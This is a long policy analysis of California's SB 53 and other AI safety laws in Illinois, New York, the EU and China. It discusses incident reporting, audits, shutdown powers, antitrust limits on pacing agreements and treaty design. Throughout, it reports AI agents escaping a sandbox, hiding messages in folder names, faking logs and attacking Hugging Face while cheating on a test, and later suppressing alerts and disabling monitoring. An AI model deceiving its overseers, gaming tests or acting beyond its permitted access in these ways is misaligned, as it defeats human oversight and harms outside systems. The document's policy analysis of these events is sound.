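SB 53 has been in force for eleven months, but outsiders know little about how well it works, because incident reports are confidential and the first anonymised totals are not due until 2027. At a hearing on 10 August 2026, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", according to Mission Local.

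### Frameworks, staff and the first alleged breach

SB 53 is meant to produce evidence about AI risks that legislators can use later, according to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report on carrying out the law. Ziosi and colleagues say California still has to settle how detailed a framework must be and how officials should sort incident reports by urgency. They regard the law as a first step and want the state to build up independent evaluation and get enough information about serious incidents.

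SB 53 is weak on checking what companies disclose. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group ARI, predicted that enforcement would depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions, because the law provides no systematic way to verify compliance. ARI also quoted Newsom's verdict that the law "does a little, not enough".

The first public accusation came from outside the government. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by ignoring its own framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. The framework requires special safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk, to stop them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do. The model had reached the high-risk threshold, but the Midas Project found no sign that OpenAI had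 added those safeguards before the release.

OpenAI replied that the watchdog had misread the framework, according to Fortune (2026), but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified its intent in the safety report published with the model. To win a case like this, the attorney general would have to persuade a court to accept the watchdog's reading of the framework over the company's. A company that words its framework loosely is therefore harder to hold to its promises, and it can explain what it meant on the day it releases the model.

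The commitments in the frameworks have also become weaker. The Future of Life Institute's latest safety index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause development near certain red lines, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. SB 53 makes such changes easier to see but does not forbid them.

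California is hiring AI experts. The attorney general's office is expanding its expertise through an "AI oversight, accountability and regulation program", according to The Standard's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation*. One contributor to the Carnegie report now works at the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports. Another has joined Anthropic, and an adviser to the project has joined OpenAI. The state is competing with the companies it oversees for a small pool of experts, and the companies can pay far more.

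### Whether OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face attack

The July attack on Hugging Face was SB 53's first hard case. The duty to report applies to any frontier developer, and OpenAI is plainly one. OpenAI has not published how much compute it used to train the two models involved, but training models of that class almost certainly takes more than the law's threshold of 10^26 operations. SB 53 covers models from the start of training, so the research model isn't exempt just because OpenAI never released it.

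The incident then has to fit one of the four kinds of critical safety incident:

| Kind of incident | Did the July attack qualify? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of, changes to or unauthorised access to model weights, causing death or injury | No | Nobody was hurt |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk | No | The agents carried out a cyberattack without human oversight, but killed nobody and did far less than $1 billion of damage |
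| Loss of control, causing death or injury | No | OpenAI lost control, but nobody was hurt |
| Deception of the developer to get around controls or monitoring | Arguable | It depends on the test exclusion and the degree of risk |

The law's deception clause does not require harm, although KQED described the law as covering only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm. The clause has four elements, and OpenAI would have had to report only if the facts met all four.

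The first is that the model used deceptive techniques against its developer. The agents hid messages in folder names and faked parts of their own activity logs. Faking a log is deceptive in any ordinary sense of the word, at least if the developer's staff rely on it. The agents also broke out of a sandbox through a software flaw, which is not necessarily deceptive.

The model must also have done this to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. The agents were trying to cheat on a test, so OpenAI could argue that evading its monitoring was not their goal. This defence is weak, because the agents had to defeat the sandbox in order to cheat, and getting around a control can be a means to another goal.

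The third element excludes tests designed to provoke the behaviour, such as an evaluation that invited agents to deceive their monitors. That wording is probably too narrow to cover the evaluation OpenAI was running, although KQED concluded that it does. OpenAI designed its test to find out whether agents could exploit flaws in practice programs, and it had built the sandbox to prevent them from doing anything else. KQED itself wrote that the models "were told to hack" but not "to leave the building".

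The remaining requirement is that the deception show a materially greater catastrophic risk. About 700 agents had worked together to attack another company using previously unknown flaws, and OpenAI paused part of its training afterwards. But the agents were looking for test answers and did not target a hospital or a power grid. Lawyers could reasonably argue either side, but the better reading is probably that the attack did show a materially greater risk, since agents with the same skills and a different goal could have done far more damage.

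The Office of Emergency Services disagreed. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director there, told the August hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. The office later told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is true of ordinary break-ins, in which people attack an AI company, but in this case an AI company's own models carried out the attack.

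If the duty had applied, the deadline would have depended on when OpenAI discovered the incident. The report would have been due by 3 August if the count started on 19 July, when the company detected the wider intrusion, and by 12 July if it started with the monitoring alert of 27 June. The agents were still inside Hugging Face's systems on 12 July. But what staff knew in June was much less alarming, and OpenAI might have reported at that stage only that some agents had misused a server.

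A later disclosure by OpenAI may be a clearer case. In early October the company reported that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). These agents were not being tested, so the exclusion would not help OpenAI, although the question of catastrophic risk would remain. Because the reports are confidential, the public cannot tell whether the company filed one.

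### What the authorities learned, and California's lawsuit

Most of what the public knows about the July attack comes from voluntary disclosure, though an OpenAI spokesperson said the company had also been in touch with law enforcement and other authorities. Mission Local reported that the outside investigators OpenAI let in had agreed not to examine how well its safeguards worked or how it handled the failure. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group, said this left open what OpenAI knew and when.

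State attorneys general then used their general powers. Pennsylvania's joined a coalition that demanded information from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, served an investigative subpoena in October and sued on 16 November. His complaint says OpenAI has admitted that its agents escaped its control in tests more than 80 times. The figure comes from the company, as IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out, and is not a count of confirmed cyberattacks. The complaint also says that in one case OpenAI's models took non-public data from Australian government websites.

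The lawsuit relies on laws much older than SB 53. Bonta alleges that OpenAI broke California's Unfair Competition Law by misleading the public about safety and letting its agents enter other organisations' systems. He also alleges that its testing was a public nuisance. He wants the court to order OpenAI to change how it works and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem that every major developer has found, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. No court has ruled on the claims.

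Bonta is also asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations, the two OpenAI entities named in the suit would owe a total of $400,000. SB 53 allows a penalty of up to $1 million for a single failure to report. A court might instead count the people whom OpenAI misled, which would produce a far larger sum. But the orders to change its practices would probably matter more to the company than the fines.

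Tess Vartanian, a legal fellow at the Center for Democracy and Technology, called both claims "novel, untested legal arguments" in Rubio-Licht (2026), *Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template*. States have usually brought nuisance claims over products such as guns and opioids, and unfair-competition claims over practices such as false advertising. Vartanian thinks even successful lawsuits are not enough, because they come after the damage. She wants rules for testing, mandatory incident reports and outside audits.

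### Audits in Illinois and California

Illinois has gone furthest on audits. Under SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, a developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must hire an independent third party every year to audit its measures against catastrophic risk. Most of the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the audit requirement follows in 2028. The delay gives auditors about a year and a half from the law's passage to develop the necessary skills, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

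Illinois requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours, or within 24 if someone could die or be seriously injured, according to *Behind the scenes of Illinois’ AI regulatory negotiations* (Moore, 2026), which was written while the bill was before the Senate. The three states define safety incidents in nearly identical terms, so a repeat of the July attack would raise the same doubts about the deception clause in Illinois as in California, but there would be less time to resolve them.

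An annual audit might well have found the weakness behind OpenAI's failure, which was that the company's monitoring software was not running on these tests. An auditor would have learned this by asking which tests the software covered. An annual audit would not have caught the attack itself, which began and ended within two weeks.

OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois bill, though both would prefer a single federal law. OpenAI calls the spread of matching state laws "reverse federalism", because together the laws create something close to a national standard.

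California has been more cautious. In September 2026 Newsom signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems for safety, and AB 1405, which creates a state register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. SB 813 takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the office of its sponsor, Senator McNerney, describes the framework as voluntary. California will therefore have officially recognised auditors but no law yet requiring frontier developers to hire one.

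### Newsom's proposal of 18 November

On 18 September, after the summer's incidents, Newsom ordered two state agencies and a panel of outside experts to recommend changes to the law within two months. Some of the ideas on their list, including an emergency shutdown capability, came from the bill he had vetoed in 2024, as CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) noted. He released their 85-page report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, on 18 November. Its recommendations would base the law on state standards instead of disclosure.

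The state would set baseline rules for safety, security and transparency, instead of leaving them to each company. Independent organisations would turn these rules into tests and apply them throughout training, development and deployment. Each organisation would need a state licence, which officials could revoke if it lost its independence or expertise, and would have to give regulators its unredacted findings.

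Rif Saurous, who works at METR, the non-profit that helped to investigate the July attack, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with developers so that developers keep working with them. According to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, the report therefore suggests that officials might assign auditors to companies. Illinois lets developers choose their own auditors.

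The deadline for reporting a critical safety incident would fall from 15 days to 48 hours, and developers would have to report more kinds of incident. Whistleblower protection would extend to contractors and former employees. Developers would also have to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development.

The shutdown power has attracted the most attention. Officials could order a company to halt a model if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk that people would lose control of it. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, the order would take effect immediately, and the developer could ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and lift the order when the danger passed. The Office of Emergency Services would then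 investigate what had happened.

This power would not have stopped the July attack. OpenAI detected the wider intrusion on 19 July, so a 48-hour deadline would have required a report by 21 July, eight days after the agents' last known activity at Hugging Face. The power would be more useful against a lasting danger, such as a released model found to help people make pathogens. Even then, an order to the developer could not stop people from using stolen or downloaded copies. Shutting down a model that hospitals and banks rely on would also cause harm, which is a good reason for the least-restrictive rule and for quick access to a judge.

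The proposal on recursive self-improvement is more tentative than the headlines suggested. The state would get standby authority to cap the use of AI to develop AI once that work created a material risk of catastrophe. "We do not recommend that the state impose a cap immediately", the report says. AI Special Session, a campaign for an immediate cap, quotes that sentence and disagrees, arguing that by the time the danger is clear it may be too late. That worry is reasonable, but a cap also requires a way to measure what is being capped. Engineers at every leading developer already write code with AI, and a legislator who wanted to limit "automated AI research" now would have to say whether that counts. The disclosures about computing power would give the state something to measure before it set a cap.

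None of this is law yet. On 23 November Newsom said his administration had drafted the legislation and that he wanted lawmakers to pass it within 30 days, before he leaves office (Saxena, *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*). By 1 December he was planning an executive order instead, so that agencies could prepare for laws that might pass in the next few months. The new Legislature meets on 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra is more likely than Newsom to call a special session, according to *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI* (Wolffe, 2026). Becerra has promised to move quickly on standards, independent verification, incident reporting and shutdown authority.

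| Measure | Status on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Enacted; takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Enacted; takes effect on 1 January 2027, with audits from 2028 |
| California's SB 813 (voluntary assessments) | Enacted; takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| California's AB 1405 (register of auditors) | Enacted |
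| State standards, mandatory outside testing, 48-hour reports, shutdown power, standby cap | Proposed by Newsom's administration |
| Limits on the pace of AI development | Proposed in a bill by State Senator Josh Becker |
| Order to prepare agencies for the new laws | Announced by Newsom, not yet issued |

### Too weak or too heavy

Supporters of the vetoed bill, SB 1047, think California lost valuable time. A former OpenAI employee told Mission Local that it would have brought state policy forward by about two years. Wiener, who wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53, believes the earlier bill would have covered the July attack. He is probably right about reporting, because that bill had a wider definition of a safety incident that did not require anyone to be hurt. But it may not have prevented the attack, because its audit duty would have begun only in 2026. OpenAI's leaders opposed SB 1047 but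 have since asked the state to strengthen SB 53.

Ro Khanna and Zoe Lofgren, two members of Congress from California who urged Newsom to veto SB 1047, told Mission Local that they do not regret doing so. Khanna objects more to states regulating AI than to regulation itself. He wants a federal AI Safety Institute to regulate reinforcement learning, which he blames for the July attack, but there is still no federal law that does this.

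Critics of SB 1047 feared that it would stifle innovation and crush open-source AI, whose developers let anyone download and modify their models. In 2025 Republicans in Congress proposed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, arguing that fragmented rules would make the country less competitive, according to TIME's *California AI Policy Report Warns of ‘Irreversible Harms’*.

The complaint about fragmentation is weak against the current laws, because a developer can meet most of its duties in California, New York and Illinois with the same documents. It would be stronger against Newsom's proposal. If California wrote its own technical standards and licensed its own auditors, and New York later did so differently, a developer would have to pass two sets of tests on one model. The report recommends that California refer to national and international standards, which should reduce the problem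 where they exist.

### The sponsors' call for a pacing agreement

The laws' own sponsors doubt that legislation can keep up. On 3 September 2026, five legislators from California, New York and Illinois, including Wiener and Alex Bores, the Assembly sponsor of the RAISE Act, called on all frontier developers to immediately set up a Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework, which the companies would negotiate and independent third parties would verify. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026) argues that coordinated pacing is probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe, and that developers should keep to it until progress on safety has demonstrably overtaken progress on capabilities.

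They added that they did not see the framework as a replacement for "robust actions at the state, federal, and/or international levels". They turned to the companies because AI was advancing faster than governments could act. In its announcement, Senator Scott Wiener's office also cited GPT-6 Astra, the first OpenAI model to reach the company's own "critical" threshold for cybersecurity.

The statement leaves the terms of the agreement to the companies. It does not say whether they should limit training compute, the use of AI in research or the release of models. Nor does it say who should verify compliance or what should happen to a company that cheats. Treaty negotiators would face the same questions, but the companies would have to answer them without any government's power to punish a violator. Wiener has not called for a complete pause, because people can already download many capable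 models, a good number of them developed abroad. An agreement between American developers would not bind foreign ones.

In his own call for pacing nine days later, Amodei mentioned antitrust waivers as one way to make coordination possible. No joint framework has followed.

### Antitrust law

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements between companies that unreasonably restrain trade. According to the law firm Holland & Knight, a court could treat a pacing agreement as an output restriction, in which competitors agree to limit the quantity, quality or pace of what they produce. Companies that break the Act face fines and civil suits, and executives can go to prison. A customer that proved a slowdown had cost it money could recover three times its loss.

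Whether an agreement is legal depends largely on which of two tests a court applies. Courts treat a "naked" restriction, whose only purpose is to limit competition, as illegal per se, without looking at its effects. Holland & Knight thinks a safety justification would probably not save such an agreement. If the restriction is part of a legitimate collaboration, courts apply the rule of reason and weigh its benefits for competition against its harms.

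Even then, a court might give safety little weight. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price pressure would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the defence because the Sherman Act does not let competitors decide that competition itself is bad for the public. AI companies would be making much the same argument if they said that racing makes their models dangerous. They would do better to present the agreement as a safety standard, since courts often judge industry standards under the rule of reason.

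The legal risk therefore depends on what the companies agree to do. A company can admit outside evaluators, as Anthropic has, without an agreement with its competitors. Companies that share safety research but set their own timetables face fairly little risk. A joint rule that a model with certain hacking skills must pass certain tests before further training is riskier, and a shared cap on training compute comes closest to a classic output restriction. The independent verification that the state legislators want would give the public a reason to trust the agreement, but it would increase the legal risk in one respect, because it resembles the monitoring that cartels need to catch members who cheat.

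Existing law gives companies that cooperate on safety some protection from antitrust liability. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, courts judge joint research ventures by the rule of reason, and companies that notify the government of a venture risk paying only actual damages, not triple. This would help with joint safety research but would do little to protect an agreement to slow down each company's separate work. Courts also protect companies that lobby together for a law slowing them all, because this counts as petitioning the government.

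The Justice Department can tell companies in a letter that it does not intend to challenge a planned agreement, but the letter does not bind private plaintiffs or the states. The Defense Production Act gives companies a defence in antitrust suits when they take part in voluntary agreements that the president has sponsored for national defence. Both options depend on the administration of a president who, according to CalMatters, has dismissed the calls for a slowdown as a "conspiracy". Congress could also pass an exemption for pacing agreements, with conditions of its choosing.

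Federal antitrust law does not apply to private conduct that a state has clearly authorised and actively supervises. California could in principle authorise a pacing agreement, but its officials would have to review and approve the limits themselves, and a court might hesitate to let one state exempt an agreement that slowed an industry nationwide. A statute that imposed the same limit on every developer would be simpler, because companies that obey the same law have not made an agreement with one another. Becker's bill could avoid the antitrust problem if it set the limit itself.

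## Which provisions of the state laws a treaty could borrow

A pacing agreement between American developers or a stricter California law would leave foreign developers free to race. But governments could copy provisions of the state laws into a treaty.

SB 53 imposes duties directly on companies, so a treaty that borrowed its provisions would have to require governments to impose those duties. The Chemical Weapons Convention works this way, requiring each member to pass criminal laws that forbid people on its territory to make chemical weapons. An AI treaty would also need duties between governments, such as sharing incident reports, because otherwise China could not tell whether the United States was enforcing its own rules.

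### Nine frameworks compared

*Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, compared nine texts on frontier AI. Six are state bills: SB 1047, SB 53, RAISE, the Illinois law and pending bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. The other three are the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, the Seoul commitments and a transparency law that Anthropic proposed.

The nine texts largely agree on how to govern a model. All of them call for developers to assess what their models could do, reduce the risks, write down how they do both, and publish at least part of the document. CSIS found much less agreement on which models and harms the rules should cover. The current state bills count only incidents with dozens of casualties or about $1 billion in damage. The EU also counts disruption of infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights and harm to the environment.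 Treaty negotiators could probably settle most of the procedure quickly but would then argue about scope.

CSIS thinks the American and European texts developed together, rather than the states copying Europe through the Brussels effect, the tendency of EU rules to spread abroad. The 10^26 threshold came from President Biden's 2023 executive order, and the same small group of people worked on both sides of the Atlantic. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported SB 1047 and then chaired a working group for the EU's Code. Rishi Bommasani co-wrote the California Report and was a vice-chair for the Code, as was Marta Ziosi, who worked on the Carnegie report about SB 53. The same few companies also commented on all the drafts.

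This shared origin would make American and European wording easier to combine. It also makes the agreement among the texts less impressive, because people who have worked together tend to reach similar conclusions. None of the nine texts is Chinese, and CSIS notes that developing countries were not represented.

### The European rival

Negotiators could start from the EU's AI Act instead. The Act requires developers of the most advanced models to evaluate them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) turns those broad duties into detailed procedures. Signing the Code is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, companies that sign get a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty. But the Code states that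 following it does not conclusively prove compliance with the Act.

The heaviest duties start at 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The Commission's AI Office can also designate a smaller model as a systemic risk. An early draft of SB 53 gave California's attorney general a weaker power, to recommend covering smaller developers, which would then have required a new law. As of May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that three models were above 10^26 operations and about 15 more were between 10^25 and 10^26, so the European threshold covered roughly six times as many. Developers rarely publish their training compute, so both counts are probably too low.

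The EU has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Commission can demand information, get access to a model for testing, require a developer to reduce risks, and have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. It prefers to start with technical discussions and to use these powers only if those discussions fail. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* reported that the powers cover any company that offers a model in the EU, wherever it is headquartered, and that refusing a request for information is itself punishable.

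The maximum EU fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). A company with a turnover of €20 billion could owe €600 million, compared with $1 million for a first violation in California. The EU can fine a developer with a turnover below €500 million up to €15 million, while California and New York have no civil penalties for frontier developers with revenue of $500 million or less.

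The European text is therefore stronger, but much of its strength comes from control over a large market. An international secretariat has no market of its own, so its members would have to agree to close their markets together.

### China's rules on frontier risk

China regulates these risks through several texts and agencies. Its broadest document is the AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, which the authorities published on 14 September 2026, shortly before the Washington summit. It sets out recommendations, according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026). Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, said the previous version was also non-binding but might preview technical standards and possibly regulations. Contributors to that version included Alibaba and Huawei.

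The South Korean news site OhmyNews compared version 3.0 with American proposals. It found that the Chinese list includes all the catastrophic risks in the American proposals, along with illegal content that threatens the state's ideology, "cognitive warfare" and harm to cultural diversity. The framework also treats supply-chain disruption caused by foreign export controls as an AI safety risk.

Other Chinese rules are more concrete. A policy issued in May requires developers of AI agents to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour, according to The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). China is also drafting a mandatory national safety standard for agents. On 1 September, a senior official at the country's internet regulator warned about frontier models that escape their test environments and attack outside systems,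 as OpenAI's agents had done in July.

China has powers that American regulators lack, but no central body for AI safety. *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, a commentary in the Slovenian newspaper *Delo*, reports that the Chinese government sent officials from two agencies to laboratories there to discuss limiting the release of the most advanced models. It adds that many of the best technical experts work at private institutes that cannot demand access to those models.

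The main counterparts to the state provisions are:

| Provision | American states | EU | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harms | More than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, in one incident | Health, safety, rights and society as a whole | The American risks plus ideology, culture and supply chains |
| Threshold | 10^26 operations | 10^25, or designation | None for safety; a draft export rule uses 10^26, size or ranking |
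| Safety framework | Published by large developers | Sent to the regulator, with a public summary where needed | State standards and security assessments |
| Incident reports | 15 days in California, 72 hours in New York | 2 to 15 days | Serious cybersecurity incidents go to the authorities |
| Whistleblowers | Special protection for safety staff in California | EU-wide directive | No policy at many laboratories |
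| Audits | Illinois, from 2028 | Outside evaluators, with exceptions | Outside testing |

### The definition of catastrophic risk

The American definition, in SB 53, is the narrowest of the three and so the easiest to borrow. All three governments worry about weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. But if a treaty adopted the whole Chinese list, the United States would have to accept that its own chip controls are a safety hazard, and if it adopted the European list, China would have to report violations of fundamental rights. A treaty would avoid both disputes if it required each country to guard against the harms in SB 53, wherever the victims live.

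A treaty would have to change some of the wording. SB 53's exclusion for lawful federal activity would have to cover every member's government, though each government largely decides what is lawful at home. Countries also have different definitions of the crimes on the state list, such as assault and extortion, so a treaty should describe the acts instead of naming the crimes.

The $1 billion threshold suits a rich country better than a poor one. A cyberattack that cost Kenya $900 million would fall below it, although the loss would be well over half a per cent of the country's annual output. Negotiators could add a lower threshold based on the size of the affected country's economy.

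### The coverage threshold

A treaty that copied California's threshold of 10^26 operations would now cover American models and probably no Chinese ones. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that no released Chinese model was estimated to have passed that threshold by 20 October. The largest had used about 2×10^25 operations. If the largest Chinese training runs quadrupled in size each year, one would cross the threshold in about 14 months. The United States would be unlikely to accept a treaty that left out its main rival's models until then. A threshold of 10^25 would cover models from both countries from the start.

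Chinese officials have used California's threshold of 10^26 operations in a draft rule. In October 2026 the commerce and science ministries proposed requiring licences to export the core technology of large AI models. The draft covers any model that passes that threshold, has at least two trillion parameters or ranks among the world's top ten on measures such as performance. The commerce ministry said the controls were partly meant to keep AI under human control, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). But the controls would apply only to exports, so they would not limit what developers train within China.

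Four Chinese models had passed the parameter threshold. Chinese developers often build large models that use only a small part of themselves for each calculation, which saves computing power. Suppose that a model has two trillion parameters, uses 5% of them for each token and learns from 20 trillion tokens. Its training takes

6 × 10^11 × (2×10^13) = 1.2×10^25 operations.

If the model used all its parameters for every token, training would take 2.4×10^26 operations. A threshold based only on operations would treat that model very differently from one that uses only some of its parameters for each token, though a developer could also avoid a two-trillion-parameter threshold by building a model just below it.

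*California Senate Bill 53* (2025) offers two useful criteria for choosing between such tests. When California's technology department reviews the law's definitions each year, it must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, and whether outsiders can verify it. A count of operations does well on the first criterion, but outsiders will find it hard to verify unless inspectors can see the developer's records. Outsiders can easily count the parameters of a model that anyone can download. A top-ten ranking fails the first criterion because nobody knows a model's rank until it is finished, and the Chinese draft does not say whose ranking counts.

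A reasonable clause would set the threshold at 10^25 operations of training compute and let a technical body designate smaller models, as the EU does. The body would need the power to act without unanimous consent. Otherwise, the United States and China could each block the designation of their own developers' models.

### Safety frameworks and audits

A treaty could require each government to make its large developers publish a safety framework and follow it. The state wording would need little change, but copying it would also let companies choose their own thresholds, which is its main weakness. Gluck observes in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* that neither law explicitly requires any particular test. A government that wanted to protect its leading company could approve an almost empty framework and still comply with the treaty.

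The EU's Code is more demanding. A developer must define levels of risk, describe the safeguards for each and decide before release whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It must also give the AI Office an unredacted copy of its framework within five business days of approving it, and estimate when it will have a model that reaches the next risk level. The requirement to make these estimates would be worth copying, because other governments would learn in advance that a dangerous capability was coming. The estimates could also frighten a rival into speeding up, so a treaty might restrict them to a small technical staff.

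Chinese developers would have to change their practices more than American developers would. Many Chinese developers withhold details of their internal safety tests, according to Colville's *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity*.

Audits could make the frameworks more credible, but a treaty should copy this provision from Illinois because California and New York do not require audits. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* explains that the EU's Code requires evaluations by independent outsiders. CSIS points out that a developer is exempt if its model resembles one already considered safe enough, or if it cannot find suitable experts. A treaty should drop the exemption for developers that cannot find experts, or have its secretariat look for them, because a developer has little reason to search hard.

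Illinois and the EU both want auditors to be independent of the developer. Under a treaty, auditors would also have to be independent of the developer's government, because China would not trust a firm that OpenAI paid and the US government supervised, and the United States would not trust a Chinese auditor. Each side could instead choose from a list of auditors from other countries, provided both agreed on what those auditors could see.

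Governments also need people who can understand the results. Delo reports that the main American testing centre has a budget of $15 million a year, compared with almost $90 million for its British counterpart, although American developers released 59 notable models in 2025 and British developers released one.

### Whistleblowers and penalties

A treaty could require governments to protect employees who report a catastrophic risk to the authorities. Europe already has a general whistleblower directive, and the Code lists non-retaliation as one sign of a healthy company. Many Chinese developers have no whistleblower policy, so even a modest clause would add some protection for their employees.

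The difficulty is deciding who should receive the reports. California lets safety staff go to the attorney general or a federal authority, which works when the company is at fault. If a government is secretly breaking the treaty, its own officials are the wrong people to tell. But a government is likely to treat employees as spies if they tell an international body about a secret project. MIRI's draft promises such people asylum. Most governments would more readily accept a duty to protect employees who report to national authorities, which would help against reckless companies but do little to expose a government that is hiding its own violations.

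A treaty could make each government fine its developers a share of their revenue, as the EU does, instead of capping fines at a fixed sum, as California and New York do. Making a government itself pay is much harder. Missouri's attorney general sued China in 2020 over the Covid-19 pandemic and won a default judgment of about $24 billion in 2025, but collecting money from a foreign state is harder than winning a judgment against it. If a government broke the treaty, the other members would have to resort to restricting trade with it or ending chip sales.

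### An incident-reporting clause

Incident reporting is the best candidate for a treaty, since the United States and China already have a channel for warnings but have published no rules on what to send through it. A clause built from SB 53 and RAISE might look like this:

| Proposed rule | Origin | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Developers report a critical safety incident to a national office within 72 hours of having reason to believe it has happened. | New York | The definition mostly requires death or injury |
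| 2. If life is in imminent danger, they tell an authority that can act within 24 hours. | Both states | The people in danger may be in another country |
| 3. The report gives the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use. | Both states | No account of the cause |
| 4. Within 24 hours, the office informs a treaty secretariat and every country that the incident affected. | New; state officials may choose whether to share reports | A government can delay an embarrassing report |
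| 5. Governments report incidents in their own laboratories by the same deadlines. | New | Nobody outside can check |
| 6. Governments may remove secrets if they describe what they removed and why. | California's rule for public documents | "National security" could cover everything |
| 7. The secretariat publishes yearly totals without names. | Both states | Totals omit whatever nobody reported |

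The definition in rule 1 is the most serious weakness. California's officials decided that the July attack on Hugging Face did not have to be reported, so a treaty with the same definition might not have led to a report either. The EU's Code covers any serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and the theft of model weights, even if nobody gets hurt. If the treaty used the Code's wording, OpenAI would have had to report by 23 July, three days after it connected the intrusion with Hugging Face, and affected governments would have known by 24 July. The Code's five-day deadline would have given OpenAI until 25 July, if the Code applied to a test of a model it never meant to sell.

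A broader definition would bring many more reports. California's lawsuit cites more than 80 cases in which OpenAI's agents escaped the company's control in tests, and a secretariat that received a report on each could miss the important ones. One compromise would be to require a report whenever a model enters someone else's computer system. That would cover the incidents involving Australian government websites mentioned in the lawsuit, but not one in which an agent only crashed its own test server.

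The EU also handles the missing cause in rule 3 better. A developer must update its report at least every four weeks until it has dealt with the incident, and send a final version within 60 days after that, with an analysis of what went wrong. The American laws only allow a developer to amend its report. They are faster when lives are at risk, though, since the Code allows ten days to report a death. A treaty should therefore combine the American deadline for imminent danger with the European follow-up reports.

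The United States has more to do than China on the first step, in which companies report to their government. Colville explains that Chinese rules from 2025 already require companies to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities. No US federal law requires developers to report AI safety incidents, and according to Delo, the White House accord does not require them to inform regulators either.

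Congress could fill this gap with a reporting rule that lets one report serve the treaty and both states. California and New York both allow officials to designate a federal reporting rule that is at least as strict as their own. A developer that chooses to follow the federal rule then satisfies the state law too. The New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) also requires developers to send the state a copy of each federal report at the same time.

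The second step, from one government to another, is harder. A report that an American model had found unknown flaws in widely used software would show Beijing what the model could do, and might also reveal flaws that hadn't been fixed. Rule 6 lets a government leave out such details, but a government that distrusts the recipient will leave out as much as it can.

### What the state laws leave out

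None of the three state laws limits how capable a company's models may be. CSIS found that release bans and shutdown powers had disappeared from one state bill after another, partly because the industry opposed them. Treaties that cap training, or let auditors stop it, would need wording from elsewhere. If California enacts the shutdown power Newsom has proposed, that law could supply some of the wording.

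The state laws are also little help with inspection across borders. California's and New York's offices mainly read what developers send them. The EU can demand access to a model, but a company usually has to cooperate only if it wants to sell in Europe. As The Standard notes, China has not proposed putting independent monitors inside its own AI companies. It would be even less likely to welcome foreign ones.

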